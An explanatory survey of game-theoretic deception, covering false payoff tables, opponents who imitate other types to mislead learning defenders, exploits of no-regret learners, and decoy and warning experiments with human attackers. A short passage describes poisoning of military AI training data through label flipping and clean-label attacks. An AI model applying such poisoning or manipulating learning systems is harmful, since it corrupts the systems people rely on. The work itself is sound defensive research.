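Exaggerating A's value works as well as understating it, because the attacker then expects to find the guard at A and mostly goes to B. But the defender has to leave A open, so it loses four times as much if it is wrong about where the attacker will go. If the defender makes B look almost worthless, the attacker expects it to be unguarded and, in equilibrium, attacks it 95% of the time. A real attacker, though, might well attack A instead and collect 2.

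The last lie makes A look better than B whatever the defender does. It needs a budget of only 0.51, since the limit applies to each column separately, and an attacker who believes it gets nothing. However, it works only on an attacker who can believe that hitting a guarded target brings a gain.

### Finding the best lie

In larger games, the best lie is hard to find because the planner's payoffs in the false game involve products of two unknowns, D and y. An exact solution needs a branch-and-bound search, which repeatedly divides up the possibilities and discards the parts that can't contain the best answer. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In Gould and Vamvoudakis's formulation, a game with five actions on each side has 41 variables, and one with 20 on each side has 461.

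They also give a faster method, which considers only lies that make the game look as attractive as possible to the planner. It finds them by working through a short series of linear programs, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. In the guarding game with a budget of 1, this method would hold the attacker to 1/3, while the best lie holds it to 0.

Gould and Vamvoudakis tested both methods on 100 random games with five actions on each side. The average gain from deception rose with the budget, and the exact method consistently gained more than the fast one. The planner in these tests always responded as the model predicted, so the results don't measure how much the deceiver would lose if the prediction were wrong.

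### Why caution doesn't help the planner

A suspicious planner could choose the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff across all the true games the budget allows. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that this planner behaves exactly as it would if it believed the values it was given.

This is because the worst possible lie overstates the planner's payoff by the same amount whatever the planner does. The deceiver could have exaggerated the planner's payoff by Δ for every reply to the action the deceiver is about to take, so the planner would get Δ less than it expected whichever reply it chose. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change which is best.

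*Quantum Deception* (Reppas, Wadi and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equivalence for quantum games, in which the players' strategies are operations on a quantum system. The worst lie in these games also only subtracts a constant.

The result depends on what the planner thinks the deceiver could have changed. Suppose the planner is an attacker that knows a guarded target pays nothing. The defender says that target A is worth 2 and target B is worth 1, but may have overstated each by up to 0.5. If the attacker believes these values, it chooses A a third of the time, which guarantees it an expected payoff of 0.33. If it allows for possible overstatement, it chooses A a quarter of the time and guarantees itself 0.375.

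If the budget Δ limited the total change instead of the change in each column, the most damaging lie would be about the action the planner was most likely to take. A cautious planner could then partly protect itself by spreading its choices more evenly.

### The price of a wrong prediction

The deceiver can be cautious as well. Gould and Vamvoudakis consider one that doesn't rely on any prediction and wants the best result it can guarantee. The lie doesn't change the true payoffs, and the planner might still play its best strategy for the true game. This deceiver can therefore guarantee only the value of the true game, and it should play as if it had told no lie. In the guarding game, that means guarding A two thirds of the time.

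The defender benefits from the lie only if it can predict how the attacker will respond. It can rely on its prediction partially, for example by guarding A five times in six. It then gains 1/12 if the attacker believes the lie and loses 1/6 if the attacker goes to B. Both amounts are half what they would be if the defender relied on its prediction fully, so the ratio of gain to loss is the same.

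Even a good prediction can fail when several options look equally good to the planner. Suppose the defender has a budget of exactly 0.5 and makes a guarded A and an unguarded B both look worth 0.5. Always attacking A is then one of the attacker's best strategies, and the model assumes that the attacker will choose it and get nothing. But attacking A only a quarter of the time looks just as good under the false values and would earn the attacker 0.75, more than if the defender had been honest. A budget of 0.51 removes the tie, but an attacker who makes small errors may not notice such a small difference.

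*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a game about decoys on a network of 16 machines. The standard solution made five machines equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's payoff would have been −76.92 if the attacker had picked the one that suited the defender, but it was about −77.4 against simulated attackers who sometimes made mistakes. With an older system for scoring the machines' vulnerabilities, nine machines were tied, and the payoff was about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

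The remedy is to plan for an attacker that usually chooses the best target but sometimes doesn't. This lowers the predicted payoff by 0.4 to 2.4 points, but the strategy did better than the standard one in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender misjudged how often the attacker made mistakes. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against some attackers that concentrated on a single best response. At least in this game, a deceiver who isn't sure of its prediction can therefore get a lot of protection for a small loss in predicted payoff.

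### What a planner could infer from a prior

Worst-case reasoning leaves out much of what a planner might know. A real attacker would have some idea of A's value before the defender said anything, and might also know that the defender tends to lie.

Suppose the attacker thinks there is an 80% chance that A is worth 2 and a 20% chance that it is worth 1, and knows that the defender will say "A is worth 1" in either case. The statement then carries no information, so the attacker still puts the chance that A is worth 2 at 80%.

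If the defender keeps to its original plan, it always guards A when A is worth 2, and guards each target half the time when A is worth 1. An attacker who knows this will always go to B, which is unguarded 90% of the time. The attacker then gets 0.9 on average, compared with 0.63 if the defender had told the truth, so lying hurts the defender.

The defender can do better by guarding A 75% of the time when A is worth 2 and never when A is worth 1. The attacker then gets 0.6 from either target. A trusting attacker would get only 0.5, so an attacker who uses the prior cuts the defender's gain from about 0.13 to 0.03. The defender would gain the same 0.03 by saying nothing, because that gain comes from the attacker's uncertainty about A, which the false statement does not increase.

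Pan and colleagues found a similar result in a game with one real asset and one decoy, where the attacker has a prior and knows the defender's policy. The attacker's equilibrium strategy leaves the defender little to exploit. Against it, the defender scored −16.68 by always reinforcing the real asset, −16.88 by always reinforcing the decoy, and −16.85 by choosing at random.

A planner can't always use this defence. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inception* that Bayesian methods require a probability distribution over the opponent's payoffs, and a planner who knows nothing definite about those payoffs doesn't have one. A wrong prior can also mislead the planner. If the attacker in the example had started out 95% sure that A was worth 1, it would have misjudged the target without being lied to.

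McMahan and colleagues study a deceiver that lies about its own goals rather than about the planner's payoffs. In one of their examples, the deceiver plays left or right, and the planner gets 1 for predicting the move correctly. The deceiver gets 5 if it plays left and the planner predicts right, and nothing otherwise. A planner that knows these payoffs predicts left, and the deceiver gets nothing. If the deceiver can convince the planner that it prefers to play right, the planner predicts right, and the deceiver plays left and gets 5.

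Unlike Gould and Vamvoudakis's planner, this one knows its own payoffs, so it can toss a coin and be right half the time whatever the deceiver wants. But the deceiver would still average 2.5 by playing left, so a guarantee for the planner doesn't necessarily stop the deceiver from gaining. The game is not zero-sum. If it were, the planner could infer the deceiver's goals from its own payoffs.

Restricting which false goals the deceiver can claim can make the best lie easier to compute. McMahan and colleagues consider only false goals that would make one action best for the deceiver whatever the planner did, so any planner that assumes its opponent is rational must expect that action. With this restriction, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

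### Zero-risk deception

Davis (2016), in *Deception in Game Theory*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, treats the design of a false payoff table as a trade-off between benefit, cost and risk. The benefit is the deceiver's gain in expected payoff, and the cost is the total size of the changes. The risk is

(probability that the planner discovers the lie) × (what the deceiver loses if the planner then counters it perfectly).

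A deception is therefore zero-risk if either factor is zero. The loss is zero if the deceiver plays the strategy it would have played honestly, because the planner's best counter only restores the original result. Davis illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, regardless of what the other does. If both confess, each serves two years. One prisoner uses a false payoff table to persuade the other to stay silent, then confesses as he would have anyway and goes free. The other discovers the lie when he gets three years instead of the two he expected, but he could only have countered it by confessing too, which would have given each of them two years.

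This is consistent with Gould and Vamvoudakis's result about cautious deceivers. The prisoner can't guarantee himself more by lying than by being honest, but lying can't leave him worse off. In the guarding game, a lie that carries no such risk gains nothing, because a defender who guards A two thirds of the time loses the same amount wherever the attacker goes.

In the other kind of zero-risk deception, the planner's results never contradict the false values. By this definition, making A look worth 1 is zero-risk, even though the defender stakes 1/3 on it. The guard is always at A, so the attacker gets 0 there and 1 at B, which matches the false table. It never finds A unguarded, so it never learns that A is worth 2. But after several attacks it would probably notice that it always fails at A and always succeeds at B. Davis's measure doesn't account for such patterns because it only compares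 each payoff with the false table.

Davis's main example is a duel between two aircraft that have each fired a missile. Each pilot decides how long to keep guiding the missile, from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 2.5, before turning away to evade the other's. Guiding for longer makes a hit more likely but also makes the pilot easier to shoot down. Each pilot's payoff is the average of the chance of hitting the opponent and the chance of surviving. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is in effect zero-sum. If neither side lies, both pilots guide their missiles for 10 seconds.

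Each side has seven choices, so the table has 49 outcomes and 98 payoffs. A search program found seven efficient deceptions, meaning that it found no other that was at least as good on benefit, cost and risk and better on one of them. Five had zero risk. The most beneficial persuades the opponent to turn away at once, so that the deceiver can guide its missile for the full 15 seconds and gain 0.095. It changes 97 of the 98 payoffs, leaving only the one that the opponent will actually receive, so the result does not reveal the deception. If the opponent learned the truth some other way and countered, the deceiver would lose 0.048.

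Another of the seven gives the deceiver the same benefit, and the same loss of 0.048 if the opponent counters it, but the opponent is certain to receive a payoff that contradicts the false table. Its changes are only about 3% smaller in total, so hiding the lie from the opponent requires only slightly larger changes. In the remaining four zero-risk deceptions, the deceiver guides its missile for the usual 10 seconds and gains between 0.024 and 0.056.

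Davis's measure probably exaggerates the chance of discovery, because it assumes that the opponent notices any difference, however small, between the payoff it expected and the one it received. But these payoffs are built from probabilities, and a single duel can't show a pilot whether the chance of survival was 50% or 60%.

The seven deceptions may be easier to carry out than they look, although each changed at least 94 payoffs. About half of the changes were smaller than 0.02, and Davis suspects that some of these are noise from the search, which limited the total size of the changes but not their number. The prisoner's dilemma needed only three changes and the guarding game only one. The payoffs in the duel also come from a formula with six coefficients for each aircraft, so a deceiver who falsified one coefficient, perhaps by making a missile look less accurate in tests, could change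 most of the table at once, though not in exactly the pattern that the search found.

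## Misleading a planner that learns from its opponent's behaviour

A planner that doesn't know what its opponent wants can try to infer this from the opponent's behaviour. Researchers have designed programs that try a series of patrol schedules, observe which target the attacker prefers under each, and then compute the best schedule to commit to. An opponent can mislead such a planner by behaving as if it had different payoffs, so that the planner constructs the false payoff table itself. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls this imitative deception.

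### Imitating another type of opponent

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example close to the guarding game. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded one. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded hit on A and 1 from an unguarded hit on B, and can observe how likely each target is to be guarded before choosing. A defender who knows these values guards A three quarters of the time, which makes each target worth 3/4 to the attacker on average. By guarding A very slightly more or less often, the defender can make the attacker choose either target. It prefers an attack on A, where it loses only about 1/4 on average.

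Now suppose the attacker always behaves as if A were worth 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker hits A and gains 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. Nothing the attacker does contradicts the false values, so the defender can't tell this attacker from one who really values both targets at 1.

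Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the attacker can do no better than to mislead the defender into playing the defender's security strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. The defender could have computed that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so at worst it has learned nothing useful.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to any finite game in which a leader learns about a follower. In one example, which amounts to a wage negotiation, an employer gains 1 if a worker does a job unpaid, and 0 if she pays him or he refuses. The worker gets 1 for a paid job, 0 for an unpaid one and 0.1 for refusing. The employer commits to a probability of paying. If she knows the worker's payoffs, she pays 10% of the time, just enough for him to accept. If he behaves as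 though refusing were worth 0.99, she learns to pay 99% of the time. His payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and hers falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

When the leader learns only from the follower's choices, the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least her security value. She can't catch a careful liar by checking whether his choices fit some payoff table. Birmpas and colleagues show that he can quickly compute the complete false table that serves him best and then behave consistently with it.

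Under this limit, an attacker in the original guarding game gains nothing by imitating another type throughout. It gets at most 2/3, the same as if it had been honest.

### Imitating first and striking later

To profit in the guarding game, the attacker must eventually stop pretending. Suppose it behaves as if B were worth 2 to it and A were worth 1. The defender then guards B with probability 2/3, expecting the attacks to come there. If the attacker suddenly strikes A, it has a 2/3 chance of finding A unguarded and earns 4/3 on average.

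During the imitation, each attack on B earns the attacker 1/3 instead of the usual 2/3. The strike earns 2/3 more than an honest round, so it offsets the loss from at most two rounds of imitation.

The attacker loses by attacking B only after the guard moves. Until then, each attack on B earns the usual 2/3, so the attacker can take as long as it likes to convince the defender. If it can see the guard's odds change, it should switch away from B at once and keep the whole gain. If it can't, it has to attack B a few more times to be safe, and two unnecessary rounds cancel the gain. A defender can therefore make imitation less profitable by concealing when it changes its plans.

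Gan and colleagues leave such a switch out of their security model because it would alert the defender and complicate the game. Suppose the defender reacts to each strike by returning to its original odds, and nine more attacks on B convince it again. The attacker can then repeat the trick every ten rounds and average 0.73. This defender would do much better to count the attacks than to reason about the attacker's preferences. Nine out of ten attacks are on B, so it would lose only 0.2 per round by keeping the guard there permanently.

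### Learning from results

The gap between 0.73 and 0.2 is the defender's average regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round, if its opponent's moves had stayed the same. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

The simplest learning rule is to choose the action with the best record so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that this fails badly against an opponent that can predict it. In the guarding game, the attacker would always hit the target the rule leaves unguarded. It would attack B twice as often as A, and every attack would succeed, giving the defender an average loss of 4/3. Against the same attacks, keeping the guard permanently at either target would have reduced the average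 loss to 2/3. Any other deterministic rule has the same weakness.

A common remedy is a rule called exponential weights, which makes an action more likely as its record improves but never certain. Hartline gives an upper bound on its average regret of

2h√(ln k / n),

where h is the range of the payoffs, k is the number of actions and n is the number of rounds. In the guarding game, h and k are both 2, so the attacker can average at most 1.00 over 100 rounds, 0.77 over 1,000 and 0.70 over 10,000. This is useful for a network that faces thousands of intrusion attempts, but not for an army that expects one landing.

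A long build-up doesn't help the attacker either. Suppose it hits B 100 times against a defender who simply follows the record. After the first round the guard is always at B, so these attacks earn almost nothing. The attacker then turns to A, where the defender loses 2 on each hit. After 50 of these hits the record no longer favours B, and the guard starts to return. The attacker has gained about 100 in 150 rounds, or 2/3 per round.

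In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove a more general result. In their model the deceiver is the leader, and its Stackelberg value is what it could get by openly committing to the best fixed odds and letting the planner respond. Under mild assumptions, the deceiver can get almost this much against any no-regret planner by playing those odds in every round. The deceiver can't get more in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the planner has only two actions, and the guarding game meets both conditions.

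### When the planner has three choices

In other games, a planner can have no regret and still give away far more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues give an example with the following payoffs, with the deceiver's first. (The 0.1 stands for any small bonus.)

| | Planner plays left | Planner plays middle | Planner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
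| Deceiver plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the planner chooses middle and the deceiver gets −2. If it plays bottom less often than that, it can't average more than 0 whatever the planner does.

But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the planner always chooses the action with the best record. The deceiver plays top for the first 500 rounds and bottom for the rest.

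| Rounds | Deceiver plays | Action with the best record | Deceiver's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 |

In the first half, left builds a 50-point lead over right, while middle falls 500 points behind. The planner therefore keeps playing left for 50 rounds after the deceiver switches. It then plays right, and middle doesn't catch up until the last round. The deceiver averages 0.9 per round.

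The planner ends with a total of 0. Playing middle or right throughout would also have earned 0, so the planner has no regret. Its records are all accurate, and its only mistake is choosing as if the future will resemble the past. Exponential weights and other "mean-based" rules have the same weakness. These rules almost always choose actions whose totals are at or near the highest.

A stricter measure, swap regret, reveals the problem. It measures how much the player would have gained by replacing a particular action with another in every round where it used that action. The planner played right in 450 rounds, and playing middle in those rounds would have earned it 450 more.

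A no-swap-regret rule in effect keeps a separate record for each action it uses. As Hartline explains, when such a planner switches to right, it starts a new record, which immediately shows that middle would be better. The planner then moves to middle, where the deceiver gets −2. Deng and colleagues prove that a no-swap-regret planner holds the deceiver to its Stackelberg value in the long run. A known method converts any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one.

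*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning rule that allows high swap regret, there is a game in which the deceiver gets well above its Stackelberg value. A planner therefore needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. But the proof constructs a different game for each rule, and the deceiver needs 2ᴺ actions if the planner has N, so the result doesn't show that every such rule is exploitable in every real conflict.

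The protection can also be slow to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the planner's mistakes gain the deceiver up to 1 each but reduce the planner's own payoff by almost nothing. If that reduction is at most 0.01 per mistake, the deceiver can still gain 0.5 per round when the planner's average swap regret is only 0.005.

Hartline also notes that no-swap-regret is not enough in games where players have private information or move several times. Most military and network cases in this field are games like this. Research on manipulating learners began with games of private information. In 2018, Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can extract everything a mean-based buyer stands to gain from a series of auctions, more than the seller could earn by always charging the best fixed price.

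### Several learners at once

A deceiver may face several planners that learn separately. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game in which a player facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value, so additional learners don't always give the deceiver more to exploit.

Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, find that a planner may also manipulate the agents it learns from. In their example, the owner of an online marketplace collects data on the sellers' pricing programs and adjusts the marketplace's rules to take as much of their profit as possible. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may gain by manipulating them jointly.

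Collina and colleagues construct learning rules that prevent this, but the sellers must compute an equilibrium of the game among themselves in every round. They also prove that no fast method can give the same protection in all games unless finding equilibria is much easier than most computer scientists believe. If the sellers can share secret random numbers, the problem reduces to the case of a single learner. Competitors may not trust each other enough to share them, or regulators may forbid it, but a single army could share them among its own planning systems.

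The table compares the learning rules.

| How the planner learns | What the deceiver can get in the long run |
|---|---|
| Estimates preferences and commits to the best response | Any outcome that leaves the planner its security value, without ever dropping the act |
| Always uses the action with the best record | Up to twice the Stackelberg value in the guarding game |
| No-regret, in a zero-sum game or with two actions | The Stackelberg value |
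| Mean-based no-regret, in other games | More than the Stackelberg value in some of them |
| No-swap-regret, one planner, no private information | The Stackelberg value |
| No-swap-regret, several separate planners | Sometimes more than it could get with fixed odds |

### What precautions cost when nobody is lying

A defender that estimates its opponent's preferences can also protect itself by changing how it uses what it learns. In Gan and colleagues' poaching example, a defender patrols one of two conservation areas. Its payoff is 1 for catching a poacher in the first area, 0.99 for catching one in the second and −1 for missing one in either. Half of the poachers are type A, who especially value the first area, and half are type B, who value both equally.

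If all poachers behave honestly, the defender gets 0.5 against type A and 0 against type B, or 0.25 on average. But a type A poacher gains by imitating type B, and then the defender gets 0 against both types.

The defender can prevent this by patrolling the first area very slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems to be type B. A real type B poacher then goes to the second area, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.005. A type A poacher posing as type B would have to go there too, and would do worse than if he had been honest. The defender's average payoff is now 0.2475, which is 1% less than it would get without the precaution if nobody lied. The precaution is therefore worth taking if there is more than a 1% chance that a type A poacher would lie.

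The same idea works in the example where A is worth 3 to the attacker, if the only other possible value is 1. When the targets seem equally attractive, the defender can guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker pretending that A is worth 1 then has to attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets about 0.5 instead of the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly. But if values in between are possible, the attacker can switch to a different lie and behave as if A were worth 1.1. The defender then guards A 52% of the time, and the attacker attacks A for an average gain of 1.43.

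For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best set of responses. They rate each set by the smallest share, over all types, that the defender keeps of the payoff it would get against an honest attacker. The poaching paper proves that in general Stackelberg games, even finding an approximately best set is computationally hard.

How much these precautions matter depends on which types are possible. In randomly generated security games, a defender that ignored deception lost very little. When Gan and colleagues added an attacker type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, the loss became large, because the other types could now gain by imitating it. The best responses recovered much of this loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. In one example from the poaching paper, a leader who ignores deception gets almost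 nothing, but would have earned 0.5 by playing the same strategy against everyone. Deception helps both sides in another example, a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to prefer cooperation, the leader cooperates, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

Planners that minimise regret are better protected against being misled, but they learn more slowly. Hartline notes that following the record is the best rule when the results in each round come from fixed odds. Against an attacker that hits B every time, a defender following the record loses at most 1. Over 100 rounds, exponential weights loses about 17, because it keeps sending the guard to A now and then. But against an attacker that can predict the defender, following the record loses about 133, and exponential weights loses at most 100.

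### Corrupting the data itself

Bresnick and Probasco argue that AI makes data corruption a possible military strategy, and they see potentially profound implications for civilian uses of data. Corrupting an enemy's data predates modern AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States fed computers data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply lines. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the project was at best mildly successful, and the enemy on the ground easily spoofed it.

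The models of imitation support the military claim in part. An opponent can make a planner's data worthless by how it behaves, without touching the planner's computers. But a planner that knows what its own targets are worth and plays its security strategy does no worse than it would with no data. In a zero-sum conflict with many rounds, an ordinary no-regret rule also gives this protection.

The civilian claim has stronger support. Buyers and sellers share some interests, so their dealings aren't zero-sum, and ordinary no-regret rules can fail. The auctions and the online marketplace are civilian examples. A company that lets a standard learning program set its prices may be easier to exploit in this way than an army in a purely zero-sum conflict.

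All these guarantees assume that the planner's records are accurate. Suppose the attacker in the guarding game can alter a tenth of the defender's records, so that some attacks on A appear as attacks on B. The attacker can then hit A 43% of the time while the records show just under a third. A defender that learns from these records keeps the guard at B, and the attacker averages 0.87 instead of 0.67. In general, falsifying a share f of the records raises the attacker's average by up to 2f per round, and the defender cannot remove this gain by learning further from the same records. An attacker that could falsify two thirds of the records could hit A every time without meeting the guard.

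A defender can usually find out which target the attacker really hit, so this fraud would be hard to keep up. Checking the thousands of images that trained a target-recognition program is much harder. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses methods such as label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to training examples, and clean-label attacks, which tamper with the examples but leave their labels correct. It warns that a surveillance program trained on contaminated terrain data might misread the battlefield.

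Such a planner may be wrong about what its own actions achieve, as well as about its opponent, so its security strategy no longer guarantees what it seems to. It is closer to the planner with falsified payoffs, for whom worst-case caution made no difference in Gould and Vamvoudakis's model. Imitation requires the deceiver to give up some good attacks, while poisoning requires access to the data, and none of these models accounts for what it takes to get that access.

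## Experiments with decoys against human attackers and AI agents

The models so far describe how a planner should respond to deception if it reasons or learns in a certain way. Researchers have also studied what attackers do in practice by having people and AI agents attack networks that contain decoys.

### Professional attackers on a network with decoys

In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 130 red teamers, people who attack their clients' networks to test them. Each spent two days trying to penetrate their own copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would but rejected every attack and login. On the first day, some participants' instructions included the sentence "There may be deception on the network."

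*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared the four resulting groups, with 123 participants in all. Every table row after the first shows an average per attacker, except the one that counts people who tried to log in. EternalBlue, which appears in the table, is a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines.

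| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the group | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Minutes before first touching a decoy | – | – | 21 | 12 |
| Decoys targeted with the main attack tool | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
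| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |
| Login alerts from decoys | – | – | 460 | 118 |

The decoys hindered the attackers. Those who faced decoys targeted 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for those on networks without decoys. Six attackers who faced decoys took valuable files, compared with 13 who did not, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Every attacker who faced decoys set off an alert on one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

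Of the commands that named a particular machine, 52% named a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is about what we would expect if the attackers couldn't tell the difference. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys. The simplest honeypot models assume that attackers can't tell decoys from real machines, and here that assumption held for professionals facing fairly crude decoys. But the participants had only a day, and more than half said their usual jobs last a week or more.

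*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues) tested deception on the computer under attack instead of across the network. The deception prevented participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

### What a warning changes

In a hypergame, the easiest attacker to fool is one who has never thought of decoys. In the Tularosa study, attackers who weren't warned about decoys got stuck on them. They received about 3,000 failure messages in total from the EternalBlue exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In pilot studies, unwarned attackers who faced decoys had blamed their tools, their skills and themselves before they doubted the network.

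However, warned attackers touched a decoy sooner than unwarned ones and aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned attackers were hunting for the deception, and one participant later admitted to wasting a lot of time on this.

Warned attackers also went beyond reconnaissance less often. They triggered 74% fewer login alerts on decoys and 70% fewer EternalBlue alerts on real machines than the unwarned group. Because both fell by about the same proportion, the warning seems to have made attackers suspicious of every machine rather than helping them identify decoys. The one participant who identified some decoys also mistook several real machines for decoys, and reported that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

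Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better if attackers know about them. They count both the extra contact with decoys and the missing logins as evidence for this, but the missing logins also mean that the defender learns less about how the attacker works. Whether to announce decoys therefore depends on what they are for. In Pawlick and Zhu's honeypot game, the defender gains more from sparing a normal machine than it loses from missing an observation. With equal numbers of normal machines and honeypots, that defender should benefit from a warning that reduces attacks on both by about 70%.

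True information made the attackers less successful, although more information can't hurt a rational player in a zero-sum game. But the participants had no score to maximise and were instructed not to compromise future operations, so holding back may have been a sensible response to a network that might be full of traps.

Warning participants about decoys had no significant overall effect when the network contained none. Some participants believed the warning, and one reported that "This network was filled with deception". The warned group reported fewer successful exploits than the control group but used EternalBlue on real machines just as often. The study therefore gives little support for announcing decoys without installing any.

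A later dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, examined more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from the study. It also found that decoys were more effective when attackers knew about the deception, and suggested that the effect lasts. This is a second analysis of the same participants, so it doesn't show that the result would hold with other people.

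The effect of the warning may also be smaller than the table suggests. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures and left out most of the comparisons that weren't significant. They do report that the warning made no significant difference to the number of decoys named in typed commands or the number of packets sent to decoys. The participants also didn't risk prison by touching a decoy. An attacker who did might respond more strongly to a warning, or might choose another victim, which the experiment didn't allow.

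### Signals that people ignored

The airline that sometimes falsely announces an air marshal relies on attackers to give up when they expect to gain nothing. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the same signalling scheme in an online game. The player acts as a dishonest employee and picks one of six computers to hack, while two security analysts each monitor one. The player then sees either a warning that the chosen computer is monitored or no warning, and decides whether to attack or withdraw.

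The warning always appears when the chosen computer is monitored, and half the time when it isn't. On average, analysts monitor the chosen computer a third of the time, so half of all warnings are true. Given the payoffs, attacking after a warning gains nothing on average, the same as withdrawing. A rational attacker who withdraws when indifferent would therefore attack only when there is no warning, which happens on 33% of turns.

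The 100 human players attacked on almost 80% of turns, and on more than 70% of turns with a warning. At these rates, they would hit about 14 unmonitored computers in a round of 25 turns. The rational attacker would hit about 8, and one who always attacked would hit about 17. The signals therefore gave the defender only about a third of the benefit the theory predicts.

Cranford and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human rationality, but players lost nothing on average by attacking after a warning. Slightly fewer false warnings would give them a reason to withdraw, as with the airline's announcements.

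A follow-up experiment with 99 people suggests that this would work only on some of them. The new scheme tracked each player's choices and, when it predicted that this would help the defender later, gave only true warnings for ten turns to restore the player's trust. Players heeded the warnings more often, but the defender did only marginally better, because a player who sees no false warnings has more chances to attack unmonitored computers without fear.

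About 44% of the players attacked at least 95% of the time, even though almost all the warnings the scheme gave them were true. Attacking after a true warning always loses points, so indifference can't explain their behavior. Many said they ignored the warnings or always attacked. They could still gain points overall, because most of the computers had no analyst watching them. Their mistakes left both sides worse off, which can happen because the game isn't zero-sum. A defender facing such players would do better to move the analysts to the computers these players prefer than to adjust the warnings.

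Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, tried to predict individual players' choices. Their model assumes that people judge a choice by remembering similar past choices, giving most weight to recent and frequent ones. The model also stores the outcomes it predicted, so a simulated player who expected to win stays confident after a loss. With this feature, simulated players attack about 79% of the time, as people do, compared with 49% without it.

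When the researchers updated the model with a player's actual choices, it predicted the next choice correctly 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the round. This is a modest improvement over always predicting an attack, which would be right almost 80% of the time. The researchers then designed personalised signals, which sometimes also leave out a true warning to catch the attacker. They tested these only in simulations, where the signals reduced attacks by just 2.7% but also shifted attacks towards monitored computers.

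The defender could predict these players fairly well, but much of what it predicted was that they would attack regardless of what it told them. An accurate model of a planner therefore doesn't necessarily make the planner easy to mislead.

### Disguised machines and fake prizes

Schlenker's Cyber Deception Game produces the best disguises for a network against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. In *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN*, Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues tested a modified version on 30 people, most of whom had some practical cybersecurity experience. CyberVAN is a testbed that simulates networks with virtual machines. In each of five rounds, participants scanned 12 machines, then chose one to attack and how to attack it. They earned between 2 and 15 points if the method matched the machine's true configuration, and nothing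 otherwise. Half faced the optimal disguises and half faced random ones.

All participants had a table that listed how many machines of each true type were behind each appearance, so they could work out the odds. Those who faced the optimal disguises chose the right method more often but earned fewer points. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large advantage from the optimal disguises, but a defender shouldn't count on the theoretical advantage without further tests.

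In both groups, people earned less than a rational attacker would have. They tended to choose machines they were likely to break into, even if those machines were worth little. In the first round with optimal disguises, for example, the most popular choice was a guaranteed 2 points, which had the lowest average payoff of all the options. Such caution helps the defender in a zero-sum game, and a defender who knew about it could make the least valuable machines look like the easiest to break into. But real attackers don't get a table of the odds, so they might not be able to tell which choice is safe.

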